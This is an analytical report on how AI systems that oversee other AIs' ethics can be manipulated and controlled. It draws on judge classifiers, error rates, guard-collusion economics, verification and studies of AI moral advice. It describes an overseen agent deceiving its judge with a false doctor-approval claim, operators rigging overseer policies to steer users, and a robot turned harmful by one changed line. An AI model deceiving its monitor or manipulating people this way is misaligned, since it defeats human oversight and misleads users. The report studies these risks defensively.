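# Controls on AI systems that oversee the ethics of other AI systems

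## What an AI ethics overseer does and how it could be used to manipulate

An AI ethics overseer (here, "overseer") is an AI system that judges the conduct of another AI system, the overseen system, and can warn, block, report or correct it. The operator is the company or body that configures and runs the overseer. Operators use overseers largely because a chat service or coding assistant produces far more output than its staff could read. The idea goes back at least to a 2016 proposal for "AI guardians", and the advisory firm Gartner now recommends a version of it to businesses under the name "guardian agents". Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* predicts that such systems will move from checking the quality of other AI systems' work to shutting down those that misbehave.

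An AI system with those powers can influence the system it oversees, that system's users and the staff who rely on its reports. Someone may try to manipulate its verdicts or use them to manipulate other people. These risks raise the question of what controls the overseer itself needs.

One example is an imaginary mental-wellness service, close to the design that Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng describe in *Copewell* (2026). Four conversational agents (AI programs that each handle part of the work on their own) talk with users. One calms anxious people, one encourages listless people, one helps energetic people plan, and one supports quiet reflection. A fifth program, the ethics supervisor, reads every conversation and can override any of the four, for instance when a user mentions suicide or an agent starts to sound like a doctor. The company employs a few human counsellors, who see what the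 supervisor flags, and competes with other wellness apps for subscribers.

### How a language model serves as a judge

Some earlier overseers used formal logic. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes a monitor that checked whether customer-service chat agents, human or artificial, followed their company's code of ethics. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, can do this job without anything being translated into logic. The operator writes instructions in ordinary language, attaches a transcript of what the overseen system did, asks for a verdict in a fixed format, and connects the verdict to an action.

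The instructions can be very short. A typical prompt, printed in full in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), tells the model to "act as an impartial judge" of two answers to a question. It lists what to weigh (helpfulness, accuracy, depth and so on) and what to ignore (the order of the answers, their length, the assistants' names), and ends with the letter for each possible verdict. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model follows the instruction to be impartial.

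Other judge models have no built-in standard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that apply whatever written policy a developer supplies at the time of use, which OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls "bring-your-own-policy". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the models classify single messages or whole chats and display their reasoning, and the developer can change the policy at any time. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, formatted as prompts. The ethical standard of such an overseer is therefore a document that people write and can edit.

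The most detailed public account of a working judge probably comes from a neighbouring field. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding assistant, which runs commands on a user's computer, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a second model approves or blocks those commands. This judge decides whether the user authorised an action, which is much narrower than ethics at large, but the mechanics carry over:

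- The instructions consist of a fixed template, the same for every customer, with three slots in which the operator states what it trusts, what to block and what to exempt.
- The judge reads a trimmed transcript, made up of the user's messages and the commands that the assistant wants to run. The engineers remove the assistant's own prose and the results of earlier commands.
- A fast first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only if it flags the command does a slower second pass reason about the case.
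- A blocked command goes back to the assistant with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over.

An overseer can also have milder options than blocking. The prototype in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) can allow a planned action, block it, suggest a modified version or ask the user a question.

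### False alarms and misses

Any such judge can make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of real violations that it fails to flag. In the wellness service, a false alarm occurs when a user writes "this exam is killing me", the agent answers with sympathy, and the supervisor breaks in with a suicide hotline. A miss occurs when an agent advises a user to stop taking prescribed medication and the supervisor does nothing.

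Lowering either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate tends to raise the other. The first pass of the Claude Code judge had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, and it missed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's wishes. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the judge had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

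Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what the test contained. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test of the same feature on 128 constructed scenarios, which found a miss rate of 81.0% and a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a later version, hardened against synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, missed 7% of those attacks. These figures can all be correct, since they come from different cases and in part from different versions.

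The share of flags that are mistaken also depends on how common real violations are. Suppose the wellness service sends 10,000 replies a day, 100 of them real violations, and its supervisor has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. The supervisor catches 83 violations and wrongly flags about 40 acceptable replies, so roughly a third of its flags are mistaken. If only 10 replies a day are real violations, the same supervisor produces about 8 correct flags and 40 mistaken ones. Counsellors who see mostly mistaken flags will presumably stop reading them carefully.

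### Why an ethical verdict is harder to prove wrong

Both rates can be calculated only if someone knows which cases are real violations. This is usually easy for a fixed rule, since anyone can check whether a reply to a suicidal user contained an emergency number. But qualified people disagree about whether the reply respected the user's autonomy or kept within the limits of what a machine should offer.

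Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most. On the factor for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 because they did not explicitly say that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Another thought it enough that a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Of the replies this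 second psychiatrist rated 4, the first rated 96% a 2. The study had only three raters, who saw isolated replies without a patient's history. Still, interviews indicated that each was applying a coherent clinical philosophy, so more careful rating would probably not have removed the disagreement.

AI judges disagree in a similar way, even with the standard in front of them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models from different developers the full text of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour and asked them to judge 5,000 replies. One model flagged 48.1% of the replies, and the other two flagged 35.5% and 36.5%. Their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One disputed reply was a home-school science plan that left out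 evolution and climate change at a parent's request. One judge passed it because it contained nothing false, while another flagged it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The researchers wrote their scenarios to force such conflicts, so ordinary conversations should produce less disagreement. These figures don't show whether the strictest judge raised too many false alarms or the other two missed too many violations.

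*WHBench* (2026), a test of AI answers on women's health, found a related pattern in more recent models. Two judges from different developers agreed best on whether an answer had followed instructions (a kappa of 0.641) and worst on whether it was equitable (0.153). The equity figure is low partly because kappa drops when nearly all the labels are alike. The judges gave the same equity label 91.7% of the time.

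This makes manipulation hard to detect. An operator who wants harsh verdicts on certain replies can apply the strict psychiatrist's standard to those replies and the lenient psychiatrist's to the rest, and each verdict will be defensible on its own. Only comparing verdicts on matched cases would reveal the slant. The overall error rates might barely change. For example, if 1% of acceptable replies mention a rival app and the supervisor wrongly blocks half of those, its false-alarm rate rises by half a percentage point.

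### Three routes of manipulation

Manipulation means changing someone's judgement or action in ways that bypass or mislead their reasoning. For an AI overseer, it means changing the verdict without relevant new evidence. Suppose a user asks a wellness agent about dosages, and the agent truthfully tells the overseer that the user is a nurse. A milder verdict may well be right. But if the verdict softens only because the agent reworded the same advice in a warmer tone, that is manipulation, whether or not anyone planned it.

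An overseen system can manipulate its overseer. For example, the encouraging agent might urge a user to give up sleep for a week to finish a project, and falsely claim that the user's doctor has approved the plan. The supervisor might then read the claim and let the advice through. Anthropic's engineers removed the assistant's prose from the judge's transcript to prevent this kind of persuasion, and they report that the judge did worse on their test of overstepping when they put the prose and the command results back. The wellness service cannot easily do the same, because its agent does little besides talk.

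**An operator can manipulate users through the overseer.** Suppose the company adds a line to the overseer's policy that classes "unverified outside services" as a safety risk. The overseer then blocks any reply that mentions a competing app or a free public clinic, and users hear only about the company's premium plan. The operator has used the policy setting as intended, without breaking into anything, and the result looks like caution. Watson and colleagues observed a harmless version of this in their prototype, where users choose sets of rules for the overseer to enforce. They added an instruction to one set to override users' requests on a certain topic and have the overseen system write a poem about trees. The overseer complied at first. The observation is informal and comes from the system's own builders, but an instruction to favour a product could be added in the same way.

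An overseer can influence people directly through what it tells them. It might interrupt a conversation to warn a user that the last piece of advice was unsafe, or flag a counsellor's referral to a bereavement group as an ethical concern. After a few such flags, counsellors may stop making the referral, though nobody has decided that they should. *First, Do No Harm* (2025) proposes an AI supervisor for training novice counsellors, which points out where a trainee breached an ethical principle, which one, and why. This may teach them well, but the proposal assumes that novices cause harm they cannot yet recognise, and such people are poorly placed to notice when the supervisor is wrong.

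The routes can combine. If an agent persuades the supervisor of its view, the counsellors receive that view as the supervisor's finding and so trust it more than if it had come from the agent.

### What a gate is

A gate is a control outside the overseer that limits what it may read, say, do and change, and under what conditions. In the wellness service, a gate might let the supervisor read conversations but not billing records, restrict its messages in a crisis to clinician-approved wording, and require two people to sign off on any change to its policy. Other software or people enforce these limits, so they hold whatever the supervisor concludes.

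An overseer's good behaviour is valuable, but it does not reliably prevent manipulation. In a follow-up to the tree-poem test, users tried to trigger the hidden instruction several times in quick succession, and the overseer began to refuse, apparently treating the attempts as suspicious. Watson and colleagues then edited the overseer's baseline ethics text to permit such overrides, and it complied again at once, which showed that anyone able to edit the text could remove the refusal.

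Some technical proposals include partial controls. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a common format for AI agents to report their condition. Under the protocol, an overseen agent cannot clear a state that its overseers have set, and overseers must register and report their own condition like any other agent. The first rule protects overseers from the agents they oversee. The second makes overseers more visible but does not limit what they may do.

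Human review of the overseen system is not a control on the overseer. A counsellor who reads the wellness agents' conversations is checking the agents, and cannot check the supervisor if the supervisor chooses which conversations the counsellor sees. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if that person receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change. Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests stopped it about 5% of the time. The AI judge blocked 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's own figures, from a test environment where the testers had nothing of their own at stake. They are reasonable evidence for having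 an overseer, but they also suggest that a person who approves its verdicts one after another would catch little. To help control the overseer, a human reviewer would have to examine the overseer's own verdicts, including those on conversations it let pass, and have the power to suspend it.

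## Arguments that an overseer needs an overseer, and where the chain can stop

### From the ethical governor to AI guardians

One of the first ethical overseers was designed for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) notes that researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech with the first working program that reasoned explicitly about ethics. Their "ethical governor" was a separate module for a weapon's targeting software. It intercepted any command that involved lethal force, translated the evidence about the situation into logic, and compared it with prohibitions and obligations based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the command violated a prohibition or left an obligation unmet, the governor vetoed it. Otherwise it looked for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position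 most likely to hit the target with the least collateral damage.

All of this depended on correct evidence. Arkin's team assumed that the weapon could tell targets from non-targets, and their test scenarios supplied that information in advance. A governor with perfect rules would still approve a strike on a school bus that the sensors had labelled a troop carrier. A later version, for health care, assessed people's behaviour. It monitored conversations between caregivers and patients with Parkinson's disease and intervened with words or gestures at cues such as raised voices.

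Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, extended the idea to AI systems in general, proposing "AI guardians" to oversee them. They argue that people cannot oversee these systems unaided, because the systems keep learning after release, make many choices on their own, and work in ways that even their programmers may be unable to follow. They describe several kinds of guardian. An interrogator investigates after something has gone wrong, such as a series of drone crashes. An auditor reviews decisions such as a hospital program's treatment recommendations. A monitor keeps a self-driving car from learning to speed as other drivers do. An enforcer warns a military contractor about repeated hacks of its computers and, if the contractor ignores the warnings, alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its clearance. An ethics bot infers its owner's moral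 preferences from past behaviour and directs the owner's devices to follow them, for instance by telling a financial program to buy only green investments.

Etzioni and Etzioni argue that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system cannot outwit it. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects but very reliable, and which a person can trip in an emergency. In their companion article, *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), however, they expect guardians to need more intelligence as the systems they oversee improve. A circuit breaker can stay simple because it responds to one measurable quantity, the current. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for whether a reply respects a user's autonomy. A guardian that has to make such judgements is not much like a circuit breaker, so there is more reason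 to check it.

They answer that the people who build and use the technology should guard the guardians, because they are responsible for it. These people should have the final say over both kinds of system, and each should have an off switch. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni more candidly admit to having "no new answer" to the question and call an off switch that is easy to find the best one can hope for at present.

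A person with an off switch can stop an overseer but still has to know when to use it. In one of their own examples, a bank's lending program turns down black applicants whose credit scores match those of white applicants it accepts, and a court has to decide whether the bank intended this or the program picked up the pattern from its data. They argue that the court needs an AI interrogator because no human expert can tell by reading the program. If the interrogator reports that the program learned the bias on its own, the court is no better able to check that finding than it was to examine the lending program.

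This objection is weaker when the problem is that there is too much for people to read. A counsellor in the imaginary wellness service cannot read 10,000 replies a day but can read 50 of them and judge whether the supervisor was right to let them pass. Reading a sample does not help when people cannot understand the material, as in the bank case. The court could still test the interrogator on lending programs whose history it knows, including some that engineers deliberately biased. That would show how reliable the interrogator is in general, but not whether it was right about this bank.

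The off switch is also a crude control for users. Etzioni and Etzioni explain in a footnote that a driver can escape the car's monitoring program only by no longer using the car. By the same rule, a wellness user who thinks the supervisor is wrongly interrupting a helpful conversation would have to leave the service.

### How one changed line made a helpful robot harmful

An AI guardian can serve the interests of whoever configures it, even if it has no motives or interests of its own, which Etzioni and Etzioni give as one of its advantages. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots. One stood in for a human playing a shell game, in which the player guesses which cup hides a ball, and the other was her assistant. Two marked spots on the floor served as the cups, and at the start of each trial the experimenters told only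 the assistant which one was right.

About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, assuming the human would follow any pointing. It then scored the result for each robot with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. One line of code combined the two scores into a single value, and the assistant took the action with the highest value if the best and worst actions differed enough in value.

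The experimenters changed only that line.

| Version | Value the assistant maximised | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Does not interfere | Waves its arms and points to the right button |
| Egoistic | Its own score | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

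The aggressive robot gained nothing for itself and never went to the right button. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that an ethics module already contains what an unethical one needs. To help someone, a robot has to predict what the person wants and how they will react, and those predictions are just as useful for exploiting or harming them. Vanderelst and Winfield consider having each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails, but they think this would not deter a determined designer or hacker. Preventing misuse would therefore take law and governance as well as engineering.

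One working example, even a small one, is enough to establish that something is possible, but not how easily other systems would turn unethical. This robot's evaluation step was a single formula, so reversing it was trivial, whereas a language model has no single formula to reverse. The experiment is not evidence about people either, since the "human" was a robot programmed to follow the pointing. Three replications of each experiment are also little evidence of how reliably the behaviour would hold up outside a small arena with an overhead tracking system.

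Still, the result probably applies fairly well to overseers that enforce a written policy, as Watson and colleagues' edit to their prototype's ethics text suggests. An overseer that can recognise when a lonely user is being pushed towards a purchase could approve the most effective push if its policy were different. Whoever can change the policy therefore needs at least as much checking as the overseer.

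### The regress as an argument

These worries can seem to lead to an endless series of overseers. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a system can do serious harm through its judgements, and nobody can verify directly that it judges well, something else must oversee it.
2. An AI overseer can do serious harm through its judgements, for instance by blocking good advice or passing bad advice.
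3. Nobody can verify directly that an AI overseer judges well.
4. So something else must oversee the AI overseer.
5. Whatever oversees it can also do serious harm through its judgements, and nobody can verify directly that it judges well.
6. So the chain of overseers either goes on for ever or ends with an overseer that needs oversight and has none.

Each added layer of oversight can leave less risk than the one before, but the argument treats the need for oversight as all or nothing, which makes its conclusion look worse than it is. Suppose the wellness supervisor misses 17 of every 100 violations, a second overseer rereads everything it passed and catches 80% of those misses, and a third rereads everything the second passed and catches 80% of the rest. About 3 violations get past the second overseer and fewer than 1 past the third. A company could reasonably stop there without claiming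 that the third overseer is perfect.

This arithmetic holds only if each overseer catches what the previous one missed. Overseers that miss the same errors add little, and later experiments suggest that AI judges share errors. Extra layers also don't protect against an operator who writes the policy for all of them. People have proposed ending the chain by putting a human authority at the top, having overseers check each other, or making the last component simple enough to verify.

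### A human authority

The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) begins his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, with the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that guarding wives is pointless because nobody can trust the guards. If every guard needs a guard, Hurwicz observes, enforcement seems impossible, since an infinite supply of guards "is not usually available". He nevertheless thought Juvenal too pessimistic, because many rules work tolerably well in practice.

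In his explanation, people can choose between legal and illegal actions, and enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. The person at the top needs to have something to lose, but does not need to be virtuous. Suppose that corrupt inspectors report to corrupt supervisors who hold elected office. Voters, who suffer from the corruption, can vote the supervisors out, and that threat gives the supervisors a reason to discipline the inspectors. The chain ends with the voters, whom the inspectors in turn protect.

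Hurwicz also gives an example that doesn't involve elections, in which members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. He calls this sort of evidence "casual empiricism", and it shows only that self-interest sometimes produces honest enforcement. He also believed in "intervenors", people whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have the power to discourage it in others. An AI overseer's operator could change it by editing its policy, so even a well-trained one may not be an intervenor.

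A human authority therefore has an advantage over an AI overseer, since a person can lose an office, a licence or a reputation. But voters can act only on corruption they find out about. Users of the wellness app would have no way to notice that the supervisor was suppressing mentions of free clinics if they never saw the suppressed replies. A sting doesn't depend on users noticing, because an outsider could pose as a user, ask about free clinics, and check whether the reply mentions them.

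It also matters which humans hold the authority. Etzioni and Etzioni give it to those who build and use the technology. In the wellness service, that is largely the company, whose interest in selling its premium plan was the reason to worry. Although the company has good reason to switch off a supervisor that malfunctions, it also has a reason to leave the supervisor running if it is quietly steering users towards the premium plan.

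### Overseers that check each other

Overseers can also watch one another in a circle. In the version Hurwicz describes, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Even if every overseer needs an overseer, three guards are enough, because the overseers don't have to form a line.

He adds the condition that "watching" means succeeding in producing truthful behaviour. The circle then works more or less by definition, so the question is when the condition holds. It fails if the guards cannot recognise each other's mistakes or if they agree to share the treasure.

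Economists have a standard model of the second failure. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), Tirole studied organisations in which an agent does the work and a supervisor tells the principal how well the agent did it. In his example, an engineer inspects a sample of the parts a worker makes, for a company that cannot judge their quality itself in time to base pay on it.

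An invented example shows how secret payments can defeat the scheme. The worker gets a $100 bonus when the engineer reports a good batch, and the engineer gets a flat fee of $50 per inspection. If secret payments are impossible, the flat fee is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If they are possible and a batch is faulty, the worker offers the engineer $40 to call it good, in order to keep the bonus. The worker is left with $60, the engineer ends up with $90, and the company has paid $150 for bad parts and a false report.

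The usual remedy is to pay the supervisor to report. If the company offers the engineer $101 for each faulty batch that the engineer can prove, the worker cannot profitably outbid it. With one faulty batch in ten, this costs the company about $10 a batch, some of which it may recover by lowering the flat fee. Without the proof requirement, the engineer could fail good batches to collect the reward. Even with it, a worker and engineer who make a deal in advance could produce faulty parts on purpose and split the $101. Tirole shows that if the two can make such deals and the company observes only that the parts arrived, no payment can make the engineer's reports useful to it. If the company later saw a sign of true quality, such as customer returns, it could tie the engineer's pay to that.

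The payments need not be money. Tirole cites the sociologist Crozier, who studied a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers, so managers had trouble learning what went on in the workshops.

Paying for reports does not carry over directly to an AI judge, which has no income to protect. The nearest equivalent to pay is the reward signal used in training, a score that makes the behaviour it follows more likely in future. Rewarding every flag would train the judge to raise false alarms, but rewarding only correct flags requires someone to know which are correct, and even qualified experts often disagree about ethical verdicts. The judge may also be lenient without any deal, because it resembles the overseen system through shared training data or a shared developer. A reward meant to outbid a bribe would not address that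 cause.

Paying for reports makes more sense for the company that supplies the overseer, because the company cares about money, although that raises the question of who should pay it. Two of Tirole's other conclusions seem easier to apply. He argues that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, and that this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. An operator could similarly replace its judge model from time to time, though a newer version from the same developer may well be lenient in the same ways. He also expects organisations that fear collusion to rely on impersonal rules and leave supervisors less discretion. For an AI overseer, that would mean fixed consequences for certain findings, whatever else the overseer concludes.

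### A last component simple enough to verify

If the final component is simple enough, people can verify directly that it works, and it needs no overseer. Hurwicz mentions car parks with devices that slash the tyres of any car leaving by an unauthorised exit. Such a device needs no guard, and drivers cannot bribe it. He thought purely physical enforcement was perhaps the least important of his answers, presumably because few rules are simple enough to enforce this way.

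The chain of overseers can sometimes stop at software. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a "consequence engine", a component that simulates the outcome of each action open to a robot and removes the ethically worse actions. They rebuilt it so that it could be examined with a model checker, a program that checks every possible run of another program for violations of a stated rule, whereas testing covers only the runs that someone tries.

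Dennis and colleagues used a test world consisting of a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre, a robot, and two simulated humans. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could divert a human by getting in the way. Using a model checker, they proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that whenever it registered a human in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall in. They could not prove that no human ever fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human.

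The proof covers every possible run of this small world, which is far more than a test could cover. But the original experiment took place in a physical space with endless possible positions, and the researchers had to reduce it to a grid before they could prove anything. They also had to supply the list of outcomes and the severity of each, so the proof covers only the choice among outcomes that the program has already labelled. Arkin's governor had the same limitation, since it depended on the weapon having correctly identified its target. Dennis and Fisher found the same limitation across the systems they surveyed, which either used very simple methods to interpret evidence or relied on an outside source to supply it in usable form.

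A language-model overseer's job is almost entirely to interpret evidence. Nobody can check every possible conversation, and a model checker cannot test for a property like "this reply undermines the user's autonomy." People might instead verify a small program around the overseer that enforces a fixed rule, such as the wellness service's approved crisis wordings or its two-person sign-off on policy changes. Such a program can be simple enough to inspect line by line.

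Such a gate limits the damage a bad verdict can do, but it cannot detect bad verdicts. It also depends on the people who approve the wordings and hold the signing keys. A verified gate therefore shortens the chain of overseers considerably but leaves some humans at the end. These people are at least easier to identify, since they approve a short list instead of thousands of individual verdicts.

### Whether the provider can run the overseer

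All of these stopping points are weaker if one company controls every link in the chain. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that oversight run by an AI provider on its own infrastructure is not governance, because governing means exercising authority over someone else. On this view, a football team that officiates its own match has no referee, however fair-minded its players are. He points out that courts, financial auditors, bank supervisors, drug regulators and licensing bodies are all separate from the parties they judge.

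Sawaf adds a technical argument about systems that evaluate their own conduct. If the same system acts and judges its actions, a fault that corrupts its conduct can also corrupt its evaluation. A thermostat, by contrast, can measure a room because it can still read accurately when the room is too hot or too cold. A provider that can configure or remove its own safeguards also controls whether they operate at all. Sawaf cites a press report that OpenAI went ahead with plans for adult content after its safety staff had raised concerns. He treats this as an example, not as proof, because it rests on one report.

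The best argument for an internal overseer is that outsiders lack access and speed. Only the provider can see inside its models, and an overseer has to judge a response before the user reads it. A quarterly auditor can do neither, so an internal overseer may catch far more violations than an independent one could.

Sawaf accepts that it might. He responds that catching violations is different from being able to show others that you caught them, and that even a brilliant auditor on the company's payroll cannot provide independent verification. He proposes a judgement layer, run by an outside body, between the AI system and its users. Every message in either direction would pass through it. It would apply rules written by public authorities, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. The proposal is only a design, with no empirical test, and he leaves the technical details to a companion paper.

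The charge of incoherence seems too strong, because companies' internal audits and safety departments can be useful even though they are not independent review. Sawaf's argument also combines two kinds of dependence, in errors and in authority, that can occur separately. An overseer that uses a different developer's model might make fairly independent errors but still depend on the operator for its authority, because it runs on the operator's servers under a policy the operator writes. The reverse is possible if an outside body runs a copy of the model it is judging.

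The proposed layer also solves less of the access problem than he claims. He criticises regulators for seeing only what AI systems put out, but a layer in the communication channel would also have access only to prompts, replies and actions. It would read every private conversation, which is a serious drawback in a mental-wellness service. Since nothing could reach a user without its approval, the layer would itself be a powerful overseer that needs checking. He proposes to check it through public rules and inspectable decisions, which puts a human authority at the end of the chain.

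His argument is stronger against letting the operator vouch for its own overseer. Stopping a harmful reply before a user reads it requires speed, but checking whether a year of verdicts favoured the company's premium plan is much less urgent. An outside body with a complete record of those verdicts could take weeks to check them, as long as the operator could not alter the record first.

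## Experiments on how AI moral judgements influence people

Users and counsellors read an overseer's warnings long before any outside body reviews them, and often must act on them quickly. The danger of manipulation therefore depends partly on how readily people change their moral judgements when an AI system tells them what is right. Researchers have tested this since at least 2021, mostly by giving people a dilemma along with advice.

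### Early experiments on moral advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, ran three online experiments in the United States and analysed the answers of 1,593 people who passed a comprehension check. Each participant imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one scenario, a recruiter had to hire one of them, and the stranger seemed better suited to the job. In the others, a prosecutor chose which of two suspicious firms to raid, and a health official chose who got the next place on a waiting list for kidneys. An adviser said either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was not, with the advice chosen at random. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that they would choose the stranger.

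The researchers also varied what they told participants about the adviser.

| Adviser | Gap between people who received opposite advice (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Impartial human | 16.0 |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 12.8 |
| Algorithm whose basis nobody knew | 11.0 |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 17.5 |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 (could be chance) |

Participants ignored the convicted criminal but followed the algorithm that imitated convicted criminals. When that algorithm approved of favouring the friend, 36% of the people it advised leaned towards the friend, compared with 15% when it disapproved. The researchers recruited the people advised by the criminal after those advised by the algorithm, so the comparison between the two advisers is less reliable than the effect of the algorithm's advice. The study also had no group without advice, so the gaps measure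 the difference between the effects of two opposite recommendations, which is larger than the effect either would have had alone.

Few participants noticed the influence. About three-quarters said they would have made the same judgement without advice, though more than half thought most other participants would not have.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports a later experiment that used real chatbot output. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers showed one of six such answers to each of 1,851 Americans, who then judged a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the "switch" version, a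 person can divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one. In the "bridge" version, someone has to push a large stranger in front of the trolley to stop it.

The advice shifted judgements in both versions and reversed the majority view in the bridge version, even when participants knew it came from a chatbot. The effect in the bridge version may have been somewhat weaker when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT rather than to an unnamed "moral advisor", but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Again, 80% said they would have judged the same way without advice. The analysis covers only the 767 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, so the results apply to fairly attentive readers.

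All of these dilemmas were hypothetical. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) tested actual behaviour with 1,572 participants. They found that AI-written advice could lead people to break ethical rules for profit as strongly as human advice did, even when people knew an AI had written it.

### Later tests and people's distrust of machines

People say they trust moral advice less when it comes from a machine, so they may discount it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes research by Myers and Everett (2025) in which people were especially wary of utilitarian advice, which judges actions by their overall consequences.

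But lower trust in AI advisers does not seem to reduce their influence much. According to a published digest, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found that participants trusted human advisers more than AI advisers but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice. The study covered 6,896 people in 12 countries.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) is probably the most informative recent test. Instead of trolley problems, it used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some saw it attributed to the model and others to an invented philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point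 scale, than people who read altruistic advice. The attribution made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

Their second study gave some of its 490 participants a reason to distrust the adviser. Participants first answered a dilemma, then asked an assistant called AdviceAI their own questions. For half of them, the researchers had instructed AdviceAI to give useless answers. When one person asked about teammates not doing their share, it suggested holding daily interpretive dance sessions. AdviceAI then appeared to give either selfish or altruistic advice on the original dilemma, and participants answered it again. Those who had seen the useless answers trusted AdviceAI much less, but its advice influenced them no less than it influenced the others. Among people who had seen only good answers, the gap between those given selfish advice and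 those given altruistic advice grew by about 24 points.

This is surprising, because people who see an algorithm make a wrong forecast often lose confidence in it quickly. Krügel and colleagues point out that it is harder for people to agree that moral advice was wrong than to agree that a prediction was wrong. An overseer may therefore lose less influence from mistaken flags than it would from mistaken forecasts.

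Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people much as an expert's did. However, some decisions, including those based on negative emotions, were resistant to it, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced by both experts and AI, but trust in AI did not predict who would be influenced.

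### AI against expert persuaders

The people in these experiments mostly read a few sentences of advice on the dilemma, whereas an AI system in a live conversation can also answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a model or a person. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

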